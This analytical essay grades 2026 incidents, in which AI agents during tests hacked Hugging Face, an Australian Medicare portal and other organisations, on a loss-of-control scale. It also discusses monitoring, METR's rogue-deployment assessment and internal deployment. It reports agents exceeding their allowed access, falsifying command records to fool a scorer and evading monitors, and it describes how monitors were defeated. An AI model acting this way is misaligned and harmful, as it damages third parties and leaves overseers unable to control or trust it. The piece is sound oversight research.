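Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real threats from routine alerts, flagged the activity, and its staff removed the intruders. When the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but not which model the system used. It had also informed law enforcement.

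OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August. The later technical report gives 17 July. At the time, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package server. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name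 of OpenAI's package server.

OpenAI's statement that its security team discovered the activity internally is therefore accurate but incomplete. The team found that agents were attacking OpenAI, but it did not establish that they had also attacked Hugging Face until a week after that attack had ended, and it needed Hugging Face's reply to do so.

### What the outside investigators could examine

The independent investigation was supposed to last two days, but Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, because OpenAI invited them back to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

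OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including unedited reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files. They estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the main research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly.

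No team could read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of the transcripts also contain falsified records of commands, left by agents that were testing ways to fool the scorer. The falsifications the investigators found were all small and obvious, but they might have missed subtler ones.

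OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the cases they mark in the text.

The agreed scope is a bigger limitation for the question of who lost control. The investigators' seven questions were all about the models, the agents' behaviour and the test. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, the warnings during training in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. There is good independent evidence of what the agents did, but the evidence on when OpenAI could have stopped them, and what it knew at the time, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

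### Did OpenAI lose control or only awareness?

OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" that shows loss of control is now possible, but does not call the incident itself a loss of control. There is some justification for that. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI took the package server offline on the day it discovered the takeover, and it shut down the active ExploitGym runs by the day after the 19 July alert. On 27 June, its staff could have stopped a run but decided not to, which was an error of judgement by people who still had control.

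From 8 to 19 July, by contrast, OpenAI could still stop the agents but didn't know that it needed to. It had lost control in the way that a driver who falls asleep loses control of a car with working brakes. By the time OpenAI's alert came, Hugging Face had already suffered the damage. In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's control loop failed at the first step, sensing what was happening.

The simultaneous stop on 12 July doesn't count in OpenAI's favour. Even if something inside the company ended those runs, that was luck, because nobody there knew about the attack.

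OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its agents for signs of misbehaviour, but not in these tests. When it later applied its current monitoring system to the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the decision of 27 June might well have gone the other way.

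Lack of awareness was only part of the problem, because OpenAI also tried to correct the situation and failed. Its repairs of 5 and 6 July kept the agents off the internet for only about two days. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

OpenAI also took longer to end all work with the research model and its close relatives than to stop the ExploitGym runs. By 23 July, staff had reported that this work had ended, but OpenAI later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. At the end of August, OpenAI was still building a tool to stop tests of a given type across the company.

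The most defensible reading is that OpenAI lost control for about 12 days and then regained it. This fits Uuk and colleagues' definition, because OpenAI could no longer reliably predict or steer the agents. It doesn't fit the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

Counting a lack of awareness as a loss of control creates a problem at the next tier up, government. Governments knew even less about the agents than OpenAI did, so they would count as having lost control too. That would raise the grade from 3 to 4, and many other undetected incidents would rise with it. It makes more sense to give the government a dash, because it had no view of OpenAI's internal tests and so had no working control over them to lose.

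| Reading | Pattern | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had the power to stop the agents throughout | ––000 | 0 |
| OpenAI learned too late, but a government could have stepped in | ––100 | 3 |
| OpenAI learned too late, and governments had no view of the tests | ––1–0 | 3 |
| Both OpenAI and governments lost control because they learned too late | ––110 | 4 |

All four patterns are cumulative, but OpenAI was the user, deployer and developer, so the incident could not show whether the lower tiers fail first. The wide range of grades is more informative, because two people who agree on every fact could give this event a 0 and a 4, depending on whether they think control requires awareness and whose awareness they count.

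### The victim as backstop

None of these patterns includes Hugging Face, a third party that was the main victim but not the only one. By late July, OpenAI had identified four accounts on four other services that the agents had accessed during the incident, two of them only to read data. The agents also launched part of the attack from an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

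Hugging Face ended the intrusion with the same measures it would have used against human hackers: it closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. This protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents, which kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. A victim's defences are therefore a backstop, though a limited one, and the scale omits them. If its tiers worked as successive backstops, a government would have been next after OpenAI.

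They also vary from victim to victim. Hugging Face is an AI company, and it used a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights that it could run on its own computers. A company with less expertise might have taken much longer to work out what had happened.

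It would be better to record third parties next to the grade, with a note on how badly the event affected them and whether they could defend themselves. This would distinguish a grade of 3 with no outside victims from a grade of 3 with an intrusion at Hugging Face. Adding a sixth tier for third parties would not solve the problem, because it has no natural place in the order. A third party may be a large technology company or a gym member who loses a place in a class.

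### Breakouts in tests that involved an outside company

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. These runs used a test environment from Irregular, a security company. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, so they didn't have to break out of the test environment as OpenAI's agents had.

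The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued, and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but decided it was still in a simulation. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package, so a third party limited the damage here too. An unreleased research model stopped of its own accord once it concluded that its target was real.

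Anthropic argues that the three incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. The distinction is reasonable and affects the remedy, since a correctly configured test would probably have prevented all three. But it doesn't show that Anthropic had control. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic didn't discover any of them until 24 July, about three months later. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. If awareness is part of control, Anthropic lost control for much longer than OpenAI did, even though its models did less damage and used only basic hacking techniques.

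Google's Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. Gemini got into one of them by guessing passwords, according to *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. The models reportedly took no information. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes the breaches to an improperly configured test.

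In the Gemini case, the deployer and the developer were clearly different organisations, since Irregular was using the model in its own test and Google had trained it. If Irregular failed to notice the break-ins in time but Google could still have intervened, the pattern is –1000 and the grade is 2. If Google was also unaware, the pattern is –1100 and the grade is 3. The grade therefore depends on when each company found out, and the tester may well find out first. In a similar test, OpenAI's models broke into a real website that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July.

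Dividing the work between two organisations helped to cause the failures in these cases, although in theory a second organisation adds a safeguard because either can end the test. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the test environments had internet access to make them realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on the arrangements. The five-tier scale can't show that two parties misunderstood each other's setup.

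Axios also reports a case from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. An agent broke the terms of service of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the institute helped to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had interacted with. The institute was acting as a deployer, but it is also part of a government. If graders marked it only once, as a government, they could produce the pattern ––010 and a grade of 4 for a breach of a website's rules. Graders should mark a public body that runs its own tests as a deployer, and keep the government tier for the state's power to intervene in other people's systems.

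## AI systems used inside the companies that develop them

AI companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Companies use these systems to write software, analyse data and help build the next model. Kwon and Casper noted in January 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said AI writes about 90% of the company's code.

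Internal versions of AI systems often have fewer restrictions than the ones customers use. Researchers may work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because refusals make a model less useful to them. An internal agent may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Employees with the right access can rewrite its instructions.

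### From five parties to three

When a company uses its own model, it is the user, the deployer and the developer at once, so the five-tier scale has only three separate parties: the company, the government and humanity. Each can keep or lose control, which gives 2^3 = 8 patterns, of which four are cumulative.

| Pattern | Who has lost control | Cumulative? | Grade (highest party) |
|---|---|---|---|
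| ––000 | Nobody | Yes | 0 |
| ––100 | The company | Yes | 3 |
| ––110 | The company and the government | Yes | 4 |
| ––111 | All three | Yes | 5 |
| ––010 | The government only | No | 4 |
| ––001 | Humanity only | No | 5 |
| ––101 | The company and humanity | No | 5 |
| ––011 | The government and humanity | No | 5 |

Grades 1 and 2 cannot apply when a company uses its own AI system internally. Suppose an engineer's agent ignores a command to stop, and a colleague on the security team shuts it down a minute later. If this happened to a customer, the event would get a 1, because the customer would have lost control as a user. Inside the company it gets a 0, because the company as a whole kept control. The next possible grade is 3, so the scale gives no early warning.

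The public also loses its usual sources of warning. When a released product misbehaves, users complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it. The Loss of Control Observatory depends entirely on users posting about what happened to them. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment generates no such signals, and that outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. An engineer whose agent disobeys will probably report it to a manager, and the report stays inside the company.

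Governments that don't know a model exists get a dash, as in the Hugging Face case. That leaves two parties, the company and humanity, and four possible patterns. Three of these are cumulative, meaning that humanity loses control only if the company does too. The exception is ––0–1, in which the company keeps control of its AI systems but humanity loses it.

That exception resembles one of the two main dangers in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry that a company could use its internal AI systems to accumulate power, undetected by outsiders, until it disrupts democratic institutions. The AI systems might obey the company throughout. The other danger does start with the company losing control, because it unknowingly gives research work to AI systems that are scheming against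 it.

### METR's test of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best evidence on how well developers control their internal agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

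Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It assessed companies rather than particular models. It designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was about to release anything, so the exercise can cover unreleased models that a pre-release check would miss.

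METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt would get past the company's safeguards).

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as success was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, and an agent would need all three to stay hidden.

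METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. That is reassuring about deliberate takeovers, but a rogue deployment doesn't require an agent to seek long-term power, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to pass a test.

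The evidence on opportunity came partly from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks that if they had, they would have raised the alarm almost immediately. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a real misbehaving model would have had to write its plans where a monitor could read them. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time.

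Overall, METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them robust. They could not hide a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

Both of those limits apply only once the company suspects something, so a small rogue deployment that nobody has noticed faces neither an investigation nor an effort to shut it down. If control requires awareness, as the Hugging Face case suggested, the company has lost control of those agents and the grade is 3, even if they are few and do no harm. If the power to stop them is enough, the grade is 0. METR's finding is therefore reassuring about what companies can do once they are looking, but it is weaker evidence about how soon they would look.

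The terms of the exercise also limit what readers can conclude from it. Any company could have withdrawn without an announcement before it approved the release of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned the redaction or anonymisation only when it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. A grader therefore can't grade the four companies separately, although their monitoring varied in quality. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its findings.

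In that report, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On 5 December 2026, METR's home page featured the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion and an assessment of Anthropic, but no second edition of the report. Each of those covers only one company and addresses a different question. It is therefore still unclear whether METR's forecast was right, though the July intrusion suggests it was, since OpenAI's agents regained internet access two days after the company had shut them out.

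### The advantage of owning the off switch

There is a good argument that internal systems are the easiest to control. The developer runs them on its own computers, so it never has to recall a copy from someone else's. Kwon and Casper note that the company controls the environment and that the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers. A developer can also monitor internal use much more closely than anyone can monitor a model whose weights are free to download. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that an AI monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes before a review.

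METR's results support this argument. In early 2026, a determined company would have kept control of its own agents even if they had resisted, but no government could have controlled an open-weight model that thousands of people had copied.

A thirty-minute delay is long for an agent, though. If an agent acted every ten seconds, it would take 180 actions in that time. Carlucci and colleagues also note that Anthropic and OpenAI say they monitor agents after a session has ended. By the time a warning arrives, engineers may already have accepted the agent's code. The warning could still prompt them to undo the change, but it would come too late to prevent it.

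Shutting a system down may also become difficult. The hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list include a company depending so heavily on its agents that it can no longer safely turn them off or return to an earlier version. They also include an employee knowing the safe thing to do but facing personal or organisational consequences for doing it. A company that runs its whole research programme on one model can still switch the model off, but doing so would disrupt all of that research.

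The most serious objection is that a misaligned AI system might pass its misalignment on to the models it helps to build. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out ways in which a developer could lose control through AI systems that carry out its research. It assumes that the company uses the system for AI research, that the system is highly capable, and that it is misaligned and inclined to scheme. If such a system had already passed its misalignment on to its successors, turning it off would be too late.

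The threat map lists possible routes. It is not evidence that any company has gone down one, and it doesn't assume that the system could carry out every step undetected. But it identifies a gap in the argument from the off switch, because METR tested only whether a company can stop an agent today, not whether it can find and undo everything the agent has contributed to over the past year.

### Losing control a little at a time

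Carlucci and colleagues wrote their definition of loss of control for this setting. It covers changes that AI systems make to a company's code, its infrastructure, and how it evaluates and deploys models. The definition goes beyond whether someone can stop the agent, because a change may stay in place long after the agent has finished.

They list six losses that a developer would find unacceptable. The first, L-1, is the loss of intellectual property, the main focus of earlier work. The sixth, L-6, is the "loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or codebase", which they consider the most distinctive risk of internal deployment. L-6 is clearly a 3 on the five-tier scale, but it is hard to grade because it can build up gradually, with no single dramatic failure.

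To show how, they describe a company in which every safeguard works as designed. Employees ask for exceptions to the permission rules, and the exceptions accumulate. Staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Agents submit more code every month, but the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin for error, and they do so at the same time because they result from the same pressures. Several safeguards that used to back one another up may then miss the same problems.

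Other changes happen overnight, as when the company upgrades its model and the monitors are still calibrated to the old one. A slower, circular change occurs when agents write code, tests and documentation that reviewers and later agents then use as their standard of what is normal. If the agents have a consistent bias, it gradually becomes part of the tests that should detect it. Even a careful reviewer may be misled, because the agent explains its code and the reviewer tends to check the code against that explanation instead of judging it independently.

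Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic developer from public documents rather than observing a real company, and they say only developers have the data to show whether such drift is happening. Still, the mechanisms are familiar from other industries, and none requires an agent with bad intentions.

A gradual loss like this has no obvious date on which the grade changes from 0 to 3. The definition suggests a practical test of whether staff can still reverse a change. A company could pick a piece of agent-written code from a few months ago, ask its engineers to remove it along with everything that depends on it, and time them. If the time rises from an hour to a week over successive drills, the company is losing control, regardless of its written procedures.

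Carlucci and colleagues separate a company's losses from society's, which is especially useful here because a company can suffer a serious loss before anything leaves its network. A developer that no longer understands its own code has suffered such a loss, but a hospital or a power grid may be unaffected. Without the separation, a grader might give an L-6 event a 5 because it could eventually threaten everyone.

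### Dividing the developer tier

If three tiers have collapsed into one company, the natural remedy is to divide the company into tiers. An engineer, a team, the safety staff and the board could each have one, since they have different powers.

| Level | What people at this level might do |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Give the agent commands, change its permissions, kill it |
| Team | Set the agent's instructions, review its code, reassign its work |
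| Safety staff | Investigate alerts, kill any agent in the company, substitute a more trusted model |
| Board and senior executives | Decide whether the company goes on using the model |

Including government and humanity, this gives six parties and 64 possible patterns of lost control, seven of them cumulative. The case of the engineer whose agent ignored a stop command would now count as a loss at the lowest level, which would restore the company's early warning.

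However, the order of the levels is hard to defend. People nearer the top have more power, since a board can end the use of a model and an engineer can end only a session, but they tend to be less aware of what the agent is doing. The engineer sees the agent's work directly, the safety staff see the cases that monitors have flagged, and the board sees a summary. During the OpenAI incident, the leaders in charge of the response rebuilt the server without knowing about the agents' message board, which on-call staff had known about eight days earlier. If control requires awareness, the people at the top can lose it first, so the pattern is not cumulative.

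The levels overlap in Carlucci and colleagues' model too, since both the engineer and the safety staff can shut down an agent. Their fuller list of public controls has 15 controllers: only six are people or groups of people, four are pieces of infrastructure, such as sandboxes, and five are AI systems that monitor agents or review code. A division by job title would leave out the AI monitors, although the safety staff depend on them for most of what they know.

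An outsider would also struggle to fill in the marks. Carlucci and colleagues went through the safety frameworks that developers publish, along with related reports and laws, and looked for who is responsible for each control. In four cases they found a task but nobody assigned to it:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
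- pausing or restricting a model, or handing its work to a weaker trusted one
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may well have these jobs in practice. But the third job on the list is the most important for grading control, and outsiders can't tell who holds it. The documents also name an executive who may approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to cut back its use.

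To fill such gaps, Stix and colleagues propose that each company set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. They also want policies on which employees may use the most advanced systems, and under what conditions. A company with these bodies could identify who had lost control and who still had it.

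Two levels would probably be enough. The lower would cover the people working with an agent, and the upper whoever has the authority to stop that agent anywhere in the company. A loss at the lower level alone would be an internal early warning, and the event would become a 3 only when the upper level also lost control. This gives four parties and 16 patterns, five of them cumulative. The company would need to disclose who can order a stop, which the published frameworks leave out. The two levels don't depend on how the company arranges its teams.

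### What outsiders can see

Stix and colleagues had to write their report despite a "significant information gap", because little is public about how AI companies use their own systems. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power and medicine. American nuclear plants have on-site government inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing. By contrast, most duties on AI companies start when they release a product, although some newer laws also cover internal use.

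Outside evaluators have begun to examine how AI developers use their own systems, mostly by invitation. The closest look at a single developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Faster research affects control because it leaves people less time to check each change, and because AI may do more of the checking.

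METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they did about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

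They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was quite unsure.

Outsiders could not easily have worked this out from Anthropic's released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that those models alone are consistent with a single jump in ability and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation no longer fits once the models Anthropic had kept internal are included.

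METR was free to publish the assessment's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other researchers can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. That is a legitimate concern, since helping developers speed up AI research could make AI less safe.

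The evidence matters because a public statement can be defensible and still make a borderline case look clear. In August, for example, Anthropic's public risk report said AI had accelerated its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. As Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, its central estimate was just under 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

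METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The first finding supports a grade of 0, and the second is the kind of advance notice that the merged tiers fail to provide. A company's own threshold can partly replace grades 1 and 2, but only if outsiders can tell when its models have crossed it.

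METR (2026) had been similarly divided about Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Part of the case rested on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

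Evaluators have also worked with much less access than METR had in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also of METR, had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

| Exercise | What the evaluators saw | What a company could do |
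|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Top internal models, their raw reasoning, non-public information | Redact its own information or withdraw silently |
| Misalignment review, Anthropic | The internal risk report | Redact or veto the review |
| Research acceleration assessment, Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

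Access has since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic reasons that it can't make everything public, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see that information and report their conclusions.

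Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that this is enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody yet has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies don't make standard claims an auditor could verify. An accountant can check a company's books in private because the rules of accounting are public. Cotra thinks researchers can't develop equivalent rules for AI risk if they have to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

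Even complete access would give an evaluator only oversight. METR can see what a company's agents are doing and raise concerns, but it cannot revoke an agent's permissions or shut down a server. Its findings could help a grader replace a question mark in the company's column with a 0 or a 1. The dash in the government's column would remain until someone told a government about the problem in time for it to intervene.

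## The Australian Medicare breach and the laws on reporting

About three weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. It did little damage, but the case is a natural candidate for the scale's fourth tier because the victim was a government. Whether it belongs there depends on what counts as a government losing control of an AI system. The breach also led Australia to consider a legal duty to report such incidents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws that impose this duty in different forms.

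### What the agent reached

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website with figures on Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the site. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's description of one of the model's tasks, which was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics.

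According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was looking for a figure on skin medicines. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. To search for the figure, it ran commands, read internal files and source code, and wrote files to the server.

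The health statistics it retrieved were totals, not records of individuals, and OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. At a press conference in New York on 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network, though investigations were continuing (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

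OpenAI first told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's public statement, which Gibson quotes, listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Stolen credentials may still work after the original flaw has been fixed, and an agency that relied on the first message would have had less reason to replace them.

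The same statement lists activity on three other Australian sites. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model sent requests through a public mapping tool and got back configuration data and logs as well as crime statistics. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information should have been open. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded material that appears to have been public. Of the four sites in its statement, OpenAI describes a model running commands on the server only for the Medicare portal. By October, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) put the total at five or more federal and state sites.

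### How the news reached the government

OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 83 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, the company didn't know about it. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, at least 29 days before OpenAI told the government.

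At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public about security flaws. The company reported a "security vulnerability", explained what an OpenAI model had done with it, and offered a briefing. Staff found the email the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox and began to verify the report after the weekend. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived.

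Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He conceded that "it is better to inform even with partial information" and agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email. Hugging Face had caught its intruders itself, but in Australia only OpenAI, whose model had caused the problem, was in a position to raise the alarm.

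The government's nine days have a different explanation. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that procedures for malicious attacks are well designed and tested but don't suit novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. That is understandable, since an email about a vulnerability looks like routine maintenance. The technical staff checked the flaw and began to fix it, as they would for any other tip-off.

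It is therefore hard to give a single date for when the government knew. The email arrived on 10 September, somebody read it on 11 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. OpenAI had the same problem with the agents' message board before the Hugging Face intrusion. The scale treats a government as one party, but the people who first learn about an incident may not be able to act on it.

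### Apology and response

Albanese made the breach public during the United Nations General Assembly. He said he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the delay and the use of a public mailbox were unacceptable. He announced a taskforce, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI, and said the government would seek urgent advice on whether any offences had occurred and whether to involve the federal police.

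In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese answered that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public. His government also told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

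On 10 November the government released the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia will create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. However, the recommendation on reporting is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it does not by itself create a duty to report. Information Age expects dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

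OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Their support is useful, but how much reporting would burden them depends on which incidents the law covers, and Australia has not decided that.

### Operator, overseer and authority

The Australian government had three possible roles in this case, and losing control would mean something different in each.

| Role | What control would consist of | What happened |
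|---|---|---|
| Operator of the attacked system | Closing the flaw, restricting access, taking the portal offline | Services Australia did not notice the agent |
| Overseer of the developer | Learning what the developer's agents are doing in time to object | Australia had no view of OpenAI's tests |
| Authority able to compel a shutdown | Ordering the developer to stop, and enforcing the order | Australia announced no such order |

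Services Australia lost some control over its own server, because an outsider was running commands on it. But the five-tier scale measures control over AI systems, and Services Australia never had control over the agent. It was a third party, as Hugging Face was. If graders gave the government tier a 1 because the victim was a public body, the pattern would be ––110 and the grade would be 4. A search for statistics on skin medicines would then outrank the far more damaging attack on Hugging Face. A government that uses an AI system as a customer is different, because it has some control over that system to lose.

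PM&C's review says AI developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models can do and how they behave. It recommends requiring prompt and detailed information sharing, and exchanging staff with the leading companies. These measures would improve oversight by giving overseers the information they need, but oversight alone would not give them control. An official on secondment at OpenAI might have seen the breach in the records in August and still had no power to stop the next one.

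The fourth tier makes most sense if it refers to the authority that can compel a shutdown. Governments rank above developers because this power lets them act as a backstop. The authority also needs enough oversight to know when to use its power, since an order to stop sent in September could not have prevented a break-in in June.

Australia's position as an authority was weak. Its public response was a phone call, a review, legal advice and plans for legislation. One recommendation is to encourage AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage" with them. This suggests that the government's influence over a foreign developer depends partly on what that developer has in Australia.

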